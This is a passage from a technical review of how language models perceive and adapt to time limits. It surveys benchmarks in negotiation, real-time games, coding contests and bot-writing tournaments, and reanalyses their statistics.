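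A model can adjust its thinking to a deadline only if it has some idea of how long the thinking takes, but it has no direct way to tell. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the prompt doesn't include which machine the model is running on.

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks and asked them to predict how long each would take. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two small open models had no significant correlation with the actual times. Estimates made after the tasks were not much better. GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, but it underestimated longer jobs with tools, giving 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

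The models also had to say which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task that looked harder was actually quicker, and GPT-5 answered only two of these correctly. The paper concludes that GPT-5 judges time by apparent difficulty. That may be true, but the other three models scored close to chance on the same pairs. If all four models were guessing, the probability that at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 is about one in eight.

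Newer models are good at estimating how long they have spent on a task when they can look up the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they had spent on 23 tasks they had just finished. With the full record of the session, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two, so the models had evidently been reading the time from the record.

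Predicting was harder. Over 222 tasks, the three models' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, depending on the model, and were mostly too high. GPT-6 Astra's were typically off by a factor of 2.9, even though it was very good at working for a requested length of time.

### Telling a model how much time is left

A harness can easily tell a model how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the manager and the other as the candidate. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the simulation deducted time for every message at 150 words a minute, and the instructions explained this. Some pairs learned only the total time at the start, while others also saw the time left at every turn.

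GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without the countdown and 97 of 300 (32%) with it. The value of the offers hardly changed, but for an offer of the same value and the same deadline, the odds that the other side would accept were about six times higher with the countdown.

Without a countdown, the model had enough turns to reach a deal but kept bargaining until time ran out, so slowness doesn't explain its failures. When the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five messages, it reached a deal 99% of the time. Under the time limit, it exchanged an average of 6.7 messages and still almost always failed.

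Knowing the exact time may not matter most. Telling the model at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without saying how much time was left, produced even more deals than the countdown. This reminder appeared from the first message on, so it could have made the model eager to settle regardless of the time left. Performance was measured by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, so a model could score as well by hurrying throughout as by hurrying at the right moment.

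In May 2026 the researchers tried telling three models to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | Told the limit once | Shown the time left | Told to track the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |

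GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when told to estimate the time itself than when given a real countdown, so it could take time into account but normally didn't. The same instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini and sometimes made it do worse. When speech used up no time, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in at least 95% of negotiations under the ordinary instructions, but in only 21% to 60% when told to track the clock, possibly because making the estimates took time.

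Repeating the original limit at every turn helped less than a countdown did, so the countdown does more than remind models that a limit exists. The repeated limit raised the share of deals by about seven points for GPT-4.1 and four for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, and did not help GPT-5-mini.

Urgent wording also shortens answers to static questions. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models questions with added sentences such as a plea for a quick answer. The answers became about 11% shorter on easy common-sense questions and 5.5% shorter on difficult science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. Savings of this size would be too small for a very slow model to keep up in a real-time game. A 10% cut would reduce GPT-6.1-sol's average reply time in Pan and colleagues' games from 19 seconds to about 17, but a step of Snake lasts two thirds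 of a second.

The same researchers built a game, BombRush, in which the model searches a grid for a bomb and every token of reasoning uses up some of the countdown. Two of the four models they tested, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote less per move as the time ran down. Their replies stayed about the same length in a version without a time limit, which suggests the models were responding to the countdown. Qwen2.5-72B's replies hardly changed in length, but they were short to begin with.

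Telling a model how much time has passed doesn't always change its decisions. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examines whether agents use a tool again when earlier information may be out of date, and compares their choices with people's sense of how much the passage of time matters. Stating in each message how many minutes or days had passed made no difference for most models and improved agreement with people by at most 4% for the rest.

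### Too slow, or unaware of the time

A countdown can help only a model that is fast enough to act on it. Sehgal and colleagues repeated the negotiation with GPT-5.1-chat-latest without the charge for speech and with a wider range of time limits:

| Time limit | Deals without countdown | Deals with countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 0% | 3% |
| 30 s | 1% | 84% |
| 60 s | 83% | 96% |
| 120 s or more | about 100% | about 100% |

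The countdown made a large difference only when the deadline was tight but possible to meet. With 15 seconds, the model was too slow even with a countdown, and with two minutes, it had enough time without one. Researchers who tested only one time limit could therefore conclude that countdowns are useless or essential, depending on the limit they chose.

Reasoning models were often too slow. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and reached a deal in none of its negotiations without a countdown and 3% with one. With reasoning off, it reached a deal in about 31% either way. Turning reasoning off therefore helped this model far more than showing it a countdown. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 reasoning tokens per message and managed only two or three messages before time ran out. Showing it the clock raised its deal rate from 1.0% to 3.3%, but it reached too few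 deals to tell whether it was aware of the time at all.

One way to separate the two problems is to give each model a time limit that suits its speed. *Timely Machine* (2026) does this in text adventures such as Zork. It measures a model's average time per step and sets the limit to a whole-number multiple of that average. A slow model then has time for about as many steps as a fast one, so its speed is not a disadvantage. Because Zork waits for the player, the researchers can also add any delay to an action and see whether the model changes its strategy.

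Another way is to ask a model to work for a set time and measure how closely it complies. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on each task for a full period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let them check a clock. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times, and Fable 1.9 times.

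Skill at the tasks doesn't explain these differences, since Fable and Sol had almost the same average score, 54.6% and 55.6%. The harness explains little of the difference either. When Fable ran in Astra's usual harness and Astra ran in Fable's, Astra still followed the requests far more closely.

Nothing happened if the agent took longer than requested, so Fable may have treated a good answer as more important than a punctual one. But even with access to a clock, Fable overran 79% of the short requests, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. In one run, it was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, said it was checking to pace itself, and answered after fifteen minutes.

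Gemini 3.8 Flash's late move in Gomoku was a similar failure on a much shorter timescale. Models with little opportunity to overthink make other mistakes. Tang and colleagues tested three fast models without adjustable reasoning effort. Overthinking caused only 0.7% of these models' failures, but 26.1% involved acting or waiting at the wrong moment, about twice the share for models at low reasoning effort.

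## Contests between models, by turns and in real time

In most of the tests so far, a model plays against a game that runs at a fixed speed. When models play each other, the opponent also needs time to think. A model that takes ten seconds per move may lose badly to a fast opponent and still beat one that takes twenty. Its score depends on which other models are entered, so it can rise without any change in how the model plays.

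The built-in opponent that beat Park and colleagues' models at the hard level of StarCraft II didn't have to wait for a server. In Lin and colleagues' head-to-head games, both players lost game time while they were thinking. Each made about 18 moves per game instead of about 42, and many matches ended in low-scoring draws. The delay narrowed the margins and made single games more random, but it didn't change the models' ranking.

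A delay is more likely to change the ranking when some models are much slower than others. In Street Fighter, for example, cutting a model's reply time by about a third was enough for it to beat an almost identical copy.

### War games in two modes

In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested much larger differences in speed with STAR, a war game for two models. Identical armies fight on a map of 15 by 15 hexagons, where forests and hills give cover and each side sees only nearby enemies. STAR has a turn-based mode and a real-time mode. In real time, each model keeps reading the state of the battle and sending orders, and can put several orders in one reply.

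Every model played every other model in its mode. Li and colleagues then computed Elo ratings, with an adjustment for how convincingly the winner won:

- expected score: *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*′ − *R*)/400))
- new rating: *R* + 32 · *M* · (*S* − *E*)
- performance weight: *M* = 1 + α*U* + β*V*

Here *R* is the model's rating, *R*′ is its opponent's, and *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. *U* is the share of the winner's units that survive, *V* is the share of the maximum game time left at the end, and α and β are fixed weights. In the ordinary Elo formula *M* is always 1, so beating an equally rated opponent earns 16 points, compared with 24 when *M* = 1.5.

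The weighting pushes strong models' ratings up and weak models' ratings down, because *M* is never less than 1 and the ratings still average 1,000, so any points one model gains are lost by others. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the best turn-based player, is 149 points above average on the ordinary rating and 206 above on the weighted one. Kimi-K2-Instruct, one of the worst, is 120 points below average on the ordinary rating and 165 below on the weighted one. Both gaps grow by about 38%. Li and colleagues interpret a weighted rating above the ordinary one as a sign of decisive wins, and one below it as a sign of costly wins, but the weighting produces these differences however the models play.

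Nine models appear on both leaderboards. The table gives their weighted ratings, with their ranks among the nine in brackets:

| Model | By turns | In real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1,206 (1) | 843 (8) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1,167 (2) | 1,085 (3) |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,099 (3) | 1,181 (1) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,007 (4) | 791 (9) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 1,006 (5) | 972 (6) |
| Qwen3-14B | 973 (6) | 1,013 (4) |
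| Qwen3-8B | 925 (7) | 977 (5) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 877 (8) | 1,157 (2) |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 835 (9) | 915 (7) |

Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its turn-based games but placed 17th of 18 models in real time. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, went from near the bottom in turn-based games to second place in real time.

The rank correlation between the two columns is calculated here from the published tables, since Li and colleagues don't report one. The squared differences in rank add up to 128, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6 · 128 / (9 · 80), or about −0.07. Of the 36 pairs of models, 17 are in the same order in both modes and 19 are reversed. Among these nine models, the turn-based ranking is almost no help in predicting the real-time one. The performance weighting doesn't explain this, since the ordinary ratings give a coefficient of −0.03.

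With only nine models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.6, and leaving out Kimi-K2-Thinking raises the coefficient to 0.26. The number of games was probably small too, because several of the turn-based win rates are exact multiples of 1/13, as they would be if each model had played each of its 13 opponents once.

The two leaderboards also come from different pools, one of 14 models and one of 18, and each pool averages 1,000. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's rise of 280 points is therefore relative to a partly different set of rivals. Li and colleagues also didn't hold the speed of the models' servers constant. A ranking can mislead even within one pool. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents trained to play a card game, reports that in 15% of the possible trios from its top 20 agents, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so no single ranking could correctly order all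 three.

Comparing two versions of the same model avoids some of these problems. By the ordinary ratings, Kimi-K2-Thinking's expected score against Kimi-K2-Instruct is about 82% by turns but only 44% in real time. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B drops from 62% to 33% against its counterpart. Both reversals suggest that long reasoning hurts more than it helps when this game is played in real time, and they are stronger evidence of this than the overall correlation.

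### Two abilities, or one ability and a delay

Li and colleagues call the difference between planning well and acting well a "strategy-execution gap". They observed it in most of the models they tested and conclude that planning and execution are distinct cognitive abilities.

A model that makes good decisions but delivers them late will do well in turn-based contests and badly in real-time ones, as in the break-even example. The leaderboards can therefore differ without measuring two separate abilities. Li and colleagues credit GLM-4.6's real-time success partly to highly optimised servers, which are separate from the model's abilities.

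Their action counts also point to delay. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct made 492 actions per game, compared with 95 for its reasoning version and 43 for Qwen3-32B, which came last in real time. The Instruct version was worse at carrying out single orders, with 31% of its commands failing, against 19% for the reasoning version. Its advantage came from giving so many orders that it still had more than four times as many valid commands as the reasoning version.

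The quality of the actions also mattered. GLM-4.6 took 178 actions per game, about a third as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and had a similar error rate, yet its rating was slightly higher.

A separate ability to act under pressure may still exist. Two models with the same latency and turn-based strength but very different real-time results would be evidence for it. The simplest way to test the opposing explanation is to slow down a single model and see whether delay alone causes the loss.

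### Slowing down one model

*ROAR*, the set of shooting games, includes such a check. Four characters move around an arena 100 metres square for up to five minutes. In the cooperative level, they collect coins together while gun turrets fire at them. In the competitive level, each tries to be the last survivor as a toxic zone closes in. There are also two-against-two and single-player levels. The model receives a screenshot and a text description and, with its long reasoning switched off, chooses a small action such as turning left or firing. In real time, the game advances every 250 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time, or every 40 milliseconds, a common rate in robotics, and a character with no new order stands still.

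For the check, the researchers ran Qwen 3.5 27B on their own hardware at the 250-millisecond setting and held back its replies. Its median latency was 0.21 seconds before any added delay. The third column gives the prediction of the earlier formula, *q* · exp(−*L*/*T*), with the turn-based score of 0.21 for *q* and a value of *T* chosen to fit, 1.44 seconds:

| Added delay | Cooperative score | Formula | Steps with a new action, all levels |
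|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.18 | 0.18 | 74% |
| 0.25 s | 0.15 | 0.15 | 49% |
| 1 s | 0.09 | 0.09 | 20% |
| 3 s | 0.02 | 0.02 | 8% |

The model was the same in every row, so the delay caused the loss. The fit is closer than expected, given that most of these scores have a standard error of 0.02. With the same *T*, the formula is only roughly right for other models. It predicts 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.13, and 0.11 for GPT-5.4, which scored 0.07.

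In the same paper, the researchers trained a small model, Gemma-4 E4B, on the turn-based single-player level, which changed its decisions but not its speed. Its turn-based score rose from 0.06 to 0.17, and its real-time score rose from zero to 0.14 at 250 milliseconds and 0.08 at 40 milliseconds. The skill it learned in turn-based play carried over to real time, as we would expect if both modes depend largely on the same ability.

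### Rivals that get worse

Five models played the main version of *ROAR*. Each cell gives the turn-based score, then the scores at 250 and 40 milliseconds:

| Model | Median reply | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 → 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.82 → 0.68 → 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 → 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.54 → 0.36 → 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.05 → 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.21 → 0.21 |
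| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.06 → 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.11 → 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 → 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.07 → 0.10 → 0.11 |

When each step lasts 40 milliseconds, Gemini 3.1 Pro keeps 5% of its turn-based score in the cooperative level but 66% in the competitive one. Its reply time is the same in both levels. It gives an order on only about one step in 81, and its character stands still for the rest. Turrets act without server delay, and in the levels that have them, they hit Gemini's characters 89% of the times they locked on, up from 31% in turn-based play. In the competitive level, Gemini's strongest rivals also stood still most of the time.

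The competitive ranking is the same at all three speeds, even though the best model is the slowest. The two fastest models reply in a tenth of a second or less, but they play too badly to benefit from their speed. STAR's ranking changed because some of its fast models were also competent.

The three weakest models seem to do better in competition when play is in real time rather than by turns, but their gains are only 0.03 or 0.04, not much more than the standard errors. *ROAR* attributes these gains to the decline of the stronger players. Results from two programs that aren't language models support this explanation. In a separate set of matches with locally run models, a policy that picks random actions rose from 0.09 to 0.12, and a rule-based bot rose from 0.25 to 0.31. Both act almost instantly, and the switch to real time can't have made either more skilled. The bot's cooperative score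 barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.34.

The scoring rule also contributes, because a quarter of the competitive score is survival time divided by the length of the match. Gemma-4 E4B killed nobody at any speed and survived slightly less long at 40 milliseconds than in turn-based play (120 seconds against 126, averaged over the competitive and two-against-two levels). Its competitive score in those matches still rose from 0.12 to 0.14, presumably because the matches ended sooner.

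The bot, which follows a short list of hand-written rules, also gives the scores a fixed point of comparison. Averaged over all four levels, it scored 0.31 by turns, below the 0.39 of both Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma-4 31B. At 40 milliseconds, it scored 0.34 and the two models scored about 0.20, even though they are fairly fast, with median replies of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds.

### Coordination and memory that take time

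Cooperation suffered so much in real time that the researchers tried two remedies. The first was to have one model control all four characters, so that it could see everything and coordinate their actions. This helped in turn-based play, but it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's median reply time from 3.2 seconds to 4.9, because the model had to read four views and write four actions. In real time, the benefit shrank at 250 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds there was little or no benefit, and separate control sometimes did better.

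The second remedy was an agent framework, which gave the model a memory of earlier events and let it reason in several rounds before acting. With it, Gemini played substantially better by turns, but each decision took 5.9 seconds. The framework made little difference to Gemini's play at 250 milliseconds and made it worse at 40. Qwen-3.5 9B was fast enough to benefit in real time too. Its reply time rose only from 0.10 to 0.19 seconds, and its score rose from 0.06 to 0.13 by turns and from zero to 0.05 at 250 milliseconds. A framework that developers tune in turn-based play can therefore be a poor choice for real-time play, depending on the model.

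Removing the screenshot to save time didn't help either. With text alone, Gemini replied in about half the time, but its cooperative score at 250 milliseconds fell from 0.13 to 0.08.

These effects do not appear in every multiplayer game. The researchers put the same real-time interface on a building game and a cooking game. Between turn-based play and the 40-millisecond setting, Gemini's success rate fell from 70% to 5% in *ROAR*, but only from 45% to 40% in the building game, and it stayed at 55% in the cooking game. Extra turns also help little when a few well-chosen messages decide the game. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game about deception in which players act whenever they are ready, the fastest model took a median of 13 turns per run and the slowest took 4. Slower models died somewhat more often when they lacked key information, but when they had it, their success was unrelated to speed.

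### Risk with a turn timer

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026) used a different kind of time pressure. Models played the board game Risk, in which players conquer territories on a map, and the first to control 65% of them won. A model had 90 seconds to plan its turn, 90 seconds to carry it out and 15 seconds to place troops. The other players don't move during that time, so in the terms of the earlier theory this is a hard deadline without decay. A plan can't go out of date, but if it is unfinished when the timer ends, the harness falls back on a default.

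Four models played 32 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20, GPT-5.1 won 6, Claude Opus 4.7 won 4 and Kimi K2.6 won 2. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, since four equal players would produce a result this uneven about once or twice in 100,000 tries. Gemini also won 10 games in each half of the series.

According to Ekne, models lose ground in such a loop when they plan for too long, run into the timer, write commands in the wrong format, or fail to follow a good plan with enough attacks. Claude ran more cleanly than Gemini, but clean operation didn't decide the contest. Gemini stood out for its long runs of attacks, with six or more conquests on 39% of its turns, compared with 23% to 29% for the others.

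The victory target also appeared in 58.5% of Gemini's written plans, but in no more than 3.1% of any other model's. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when the target appeared in the plan and 4.1 on other turns. But most of the turns when it appeared were Gemini's, so the difference may only reflect that Gemini played better.

Ekne then separated planning from execution. Four models wrote the plans, and the same fast, cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried all of them out:

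| Planner | Wins, own execution | Wins, shared execution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.5) | 6 | 8 |
| Claude | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 6 |

The second column is what we would expect from four equal planners. Gemini's fall from 20 wins to 8 is too large to be chance, so much of its lead must have come from something other than its plans. Ekne concludes that the first contest mostly compared whole systems rather than planning ability.

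The result doesn't show that the four models plan equally well. Thirty-two games are often too few to reveal a moderate difference, and the OpenAI model changed between the two contests. Gemini 3 Flash may also have made little use of the plans, in which case even bad plans would have done no harm. In a smaller test of 15 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans with Flash's execution won 8, Pro alone won 4 and Flash alone won 3. This suggests that the plans help, but three equal players would quite often produce such a split. The combination cost $2.80, compared with $6.28 for Pro alone.

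Ekne also did not run the games without timers, so execution may have mattered either because the models were short of time or because choosing attacks one by one is a different task from writing a plan.

### Defusing a bomb together

Cooperation adds another delay, because each player has to wait for information from the other. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) tested this with the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One player sees a bomb covered in puzzles, but only the other player, who can't see it, has the manual. They exchange messages until they solve every puzzle, make three mistakes or run out of time. On the paused clock, each turn by the player with the bomb takes three seconds off the countdown.

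For each of five models, two copies worked together to defuse ten bombs, each with three or four puzzles. With the clock running, no pair defused a bomb, and the five pairs solved 15 puzzles in total. The weakest of ten human pairs solved 18, and nine of the ten defused at least one bomb. The people spoke to each other, while the models typed. Pausing the clock helped the models only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each defused one bomb.

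These bombs were too hard to show the effect of time pressure, so Parekh and colleagues also made 110 bombs with one puzzle each. On average, the models defused 9.5% of them with the clock running and 24.4% with it paused. In a puzzle that requires clicking through letters to find a password, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 20% to 100% when the clock was paused. It made about 44 clicks on average with the clock paused, but with the clock running it made only about 34 before time ran out.

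Time pressure also hid other weaknesses. On the larger bombs, only 10% of GPT-5.2's failures on the running clock came from making three mistakes, compared with 67% on the paused clock, where it had time to get far enough to make them. An evaluator who saw only the timed results might conclude that a faster server would solve the problem.

The partner matters as much here as the opponent does in a contest. Across all pairings of models in paused games, success ranged from 6% to 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with Gemini 3 Flash reading the manual (40.9%) than with a copy of itself (39.1%), and worse with each of the other three models. A model's score with a copy of itself may therefore not show how well it works with other partners.

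Parekh and colleagues also gave the models static tests of the skills the game requires, including 884 multiple-choice questions about the manual. This allows a rare three-way comparison:

| Model | Manual questions correct | Bombs defused, clock running | Bombs defused, clock paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.3% | 16 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.3% | 14 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4% | 9 | 42 |
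| Qwen3.5 27B | 56.0% | 8 | 12 |
| InternVL 3.5 38B | 36.1% | 5 | 14 |

They conclude that the static scores don't predict play, and cite Gemini's mediocre results in the paused games. But the five models rank in the same order on the manual questions as they do in real time, and also on a second set of questions about pictures of the bomb. GPT-5.2 defused 33 fewer bombs with the clock running than with it paused, while Gemini defused only 7 fewer, which happened to restore the static order. In real time, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are two bombs apart, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 are one apart, so a second run could easily produce a different order. All five models played with extended reasoning switched off, because in early trials they often spent about a minute thinking before each reply.

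## Thinking done before the clock starts: programs and written instructions

A model can do its thinking before the game begins by writing a program, or instructions for a faster model, to use during play. Its speed then doesn't matter during the game, so skill on static coding and reasoning tests should carry over better. Wen and colleagues' planner wrote programs for Freeway and Snake, but these test the idea only partly because the game was already running while the model wrote them.

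LLM Skirmish (2026) is a tournament in which models write programs that fight each other. It grew out of the related puzzle of why leading models could write whole software projects in one attempt but struggled to get out of a cave in the video game Pokémon Red.

### Deadlines on problems that stay the same

Programming contests have strict time limits, and models now do extremely well in them. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten in a combined 677 minutes. This total is longer than the contest because ICPC measures the time for each solved problem from the start of the contest, then adds the times together.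 It uses the total only to rank teams that solve the same number of problems.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, holds a yearly final with two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants try to find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem. In 2025, an OpenAI model led this division for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives its score in the algorithm division as 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. OpenAI's system solved problem D only after about three hours and several failed attempts, and problem E took even longer.

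Problem D did not change during the contest, so whatever the system had worked out in the first hour was still true in the third, and its late answer still earned points. In the formula for latency-sensitive tasks, the state at *t* + Δ equals the state at *t* until the contest ends, so a slow model loses little or nothing if it finishes in time. A deadline limits how long a model can think, while a changing world also makes its earlier thinking out of date.

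A problem that doesn't change is also easy to reuse. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes a benchmark that the Japanese company Sakana AI built from past AtCoder heuristic problems. Sakana AI reports that its agent then entered a live four-hour contest and finished ahead of 804 people.

Extra computation, which hurts a model working against a running clock, also helps in contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports results on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Training raised a small model's score on the 2025 problems from 130 points to 291. Repeatedly generating, checking and refining solutions then raised it to 468, so more than half of the gain came from extra computation at answering time. A larger system scored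 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 contest under the same time limits as the students, the best of whom scored 498.27.

Preparation for a contest can matter as much as speed during it. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams make a web service run faster. The blog post *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026) describes how an engineer spent more than three months refining a harness for Anthropic's Claude Code, partly on past problems. On the day, Claude Code ran for eight hours without help and got the top score. One of the harness's tools used the score history and the time left to decide when to stop, much like the programs from the 1980s and 1990s that estimated the value of further computation. However, a person did much of the preparation, so the win is weaker evidence of what the model could have prepared alone.

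### A StarCraft bot written in an hour

In a programming contest, the problem stays the same while contestants write their programs, and a judge then runs each finished program on fixed inputs. StarSkirmish Bench also gives models a deadline for writing a program, but the program then has to play StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight.

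*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave ten models one hour each to write a bot in C++, and repeated this five times per model. During the hour, a model could compile its code, play practice games and read reports on them. The harness collected the code when time ran out, and the model took no part in the games that followed. The game runs at 24 frames a second and a bot can give orders on any frame, so it can react far faster than a language model.

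The 50 bots joined nine competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots. Every bot played every other one six times, or 366 games each. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games and converted a model's average rating *R* into a score:

- *G*(*R*) = the expected score by the ordinary Elo formula, averaged over the twelve bots not written by models
- score = 100 · (*G*(*R*) − *G*(weakest)) / (*G*(strongest) − *G*(weakest))

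The weakest demonstration bot therefore scores 0, and Stardust, the strongest human-written bot, scores 100. A score of 50 means a bot's expected share of wins is halfway between theirs, not that it wins half its games. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first, and they and GPT-6 Sol were clearly ahead of the other seven models.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) followed in October and tested nine models. It replaced the ratings with win rates against a fixed set of 13 bots, so adding a model no longer changes the scores of the others. GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second, while Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each won between 37% and 39% of their games. Opus was no longer level with Astra, but it is unclear why, because the new version also used each company's own harness and raised the reasoning effort.

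The ranking of those three models means little. Gemini's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, which suggests a standard error of three or four points on its average.

A win rate of 38% is better than it sounds. Three of the 13 opponents are demonstration bots, but a bot that always beat them would still have to win about 19% of its games against the ten competitive bots to reach 38%. Against three of the strongest human-written bots, however, Astra won only 7% of its games. McPheeters notes that the one-hour limit is a factor.

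The models could also practise against all 13 bots they would face in the final games. The win rates therefore measure how well a model prepares for known opponents, and a bot could do worse against unfamiliar ones.

### Coding scores and bot scores

In September, the StarSkirmish ranking correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks. By October, some of that agreement had disappeared. The Spearman correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, was only 0.26, and Astra tied for fourth place on the index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranked near the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but near the bottom in StarCraft. Epoch AI's software engineering scores also differ from the StarCraft order, with Fable 5.1 slightly ahead of Astra.

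The results still tracked two other tests: one of olympiad programming problems solved in C++, and WeirdML, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks. McPheeters suggests that companies tune their models for the most popular benchmarks, which makes those scores less informative. Another possible reason is that olympiad problems and StarCraft bots require similar skills, including fluent C++. With nine models, though, a correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.8, and the change of harness could also have reordered the models.

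A high score on a hard static test does not guarantee strong play. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, yet Astra's bots lost almost every game against the best human-written ones. No model had to answer quickly during those games, so slow replies can't explain the losses.

The best predictor of a model's StarCraft score was how often it practised against the seven strongest bots. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing those seven early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. This practice may have improved their code, or better models may choose harder opponents. Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37% after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

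### The same game played live

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play StarCraft directly against each other in 171 matches. OpenAI's Astra won all 18 of its games at the "xhigh" effort setting, 16 of 18 at medium and 14 of 18 at low. It made 12.6 actions a minute at xhigh and twice as many at low. More thinking did not obviously hurt its results, although the four-win gap between xhigh and low could be chance.

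Swerdlow judges that no model played above beginner level, and that a beginner using one simple early attack would have won every game. Older models in particular tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. In one match, Grok 4.6 sent only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a fighting unit.

The StarSkirmish bots appear to play far better than the live models, which supports the idea that models can use more of their skill when they prepare in advance. The comparison is loose because the two groups never played each other and the models had different tools. Bots also have an advantage besides timing, because they follow their plans with perfect consistency, while a live model can lose track of what it was doing. Swerdlow saw models split the work between several copies, and one copy sent soldiers to attack one at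 a time while another was trying to build up an army.

### Revising the code between rounds

A program that works against an opponent may fail once that opponent changes. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) studied this with eight models and six games, including poker, tank combat and BattleSnake, in which programs steer rival snakes around a grid. In each of 1,680 tournaments, two models edited their programs, the programs played, and both models received the logs before editing again, for 15 rounds. A model had up to 30 turns for each edit and carried over from earlier rounds only what it had written in its files. The opponent's program changes between rounds but not during an edit, so models have to adapt to changes but don't have to react in real time.

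Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall Elo rating (1,389), followed by GPT-5 (1,360) and o3 (1,343), but the order differed greatly between some games. Calculated from the published ratings, the Spearman correlation between the BattleSnake and poker rankings is 0.79. Between poker and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer, it is only 0.19. GPT-5 mini, for example, came second in poker and last in Core War. Rankings can differ this much even when every model does its thinking in advance, so a low correlation between a static test and a real-time game isn't necessarily due to time pressure.

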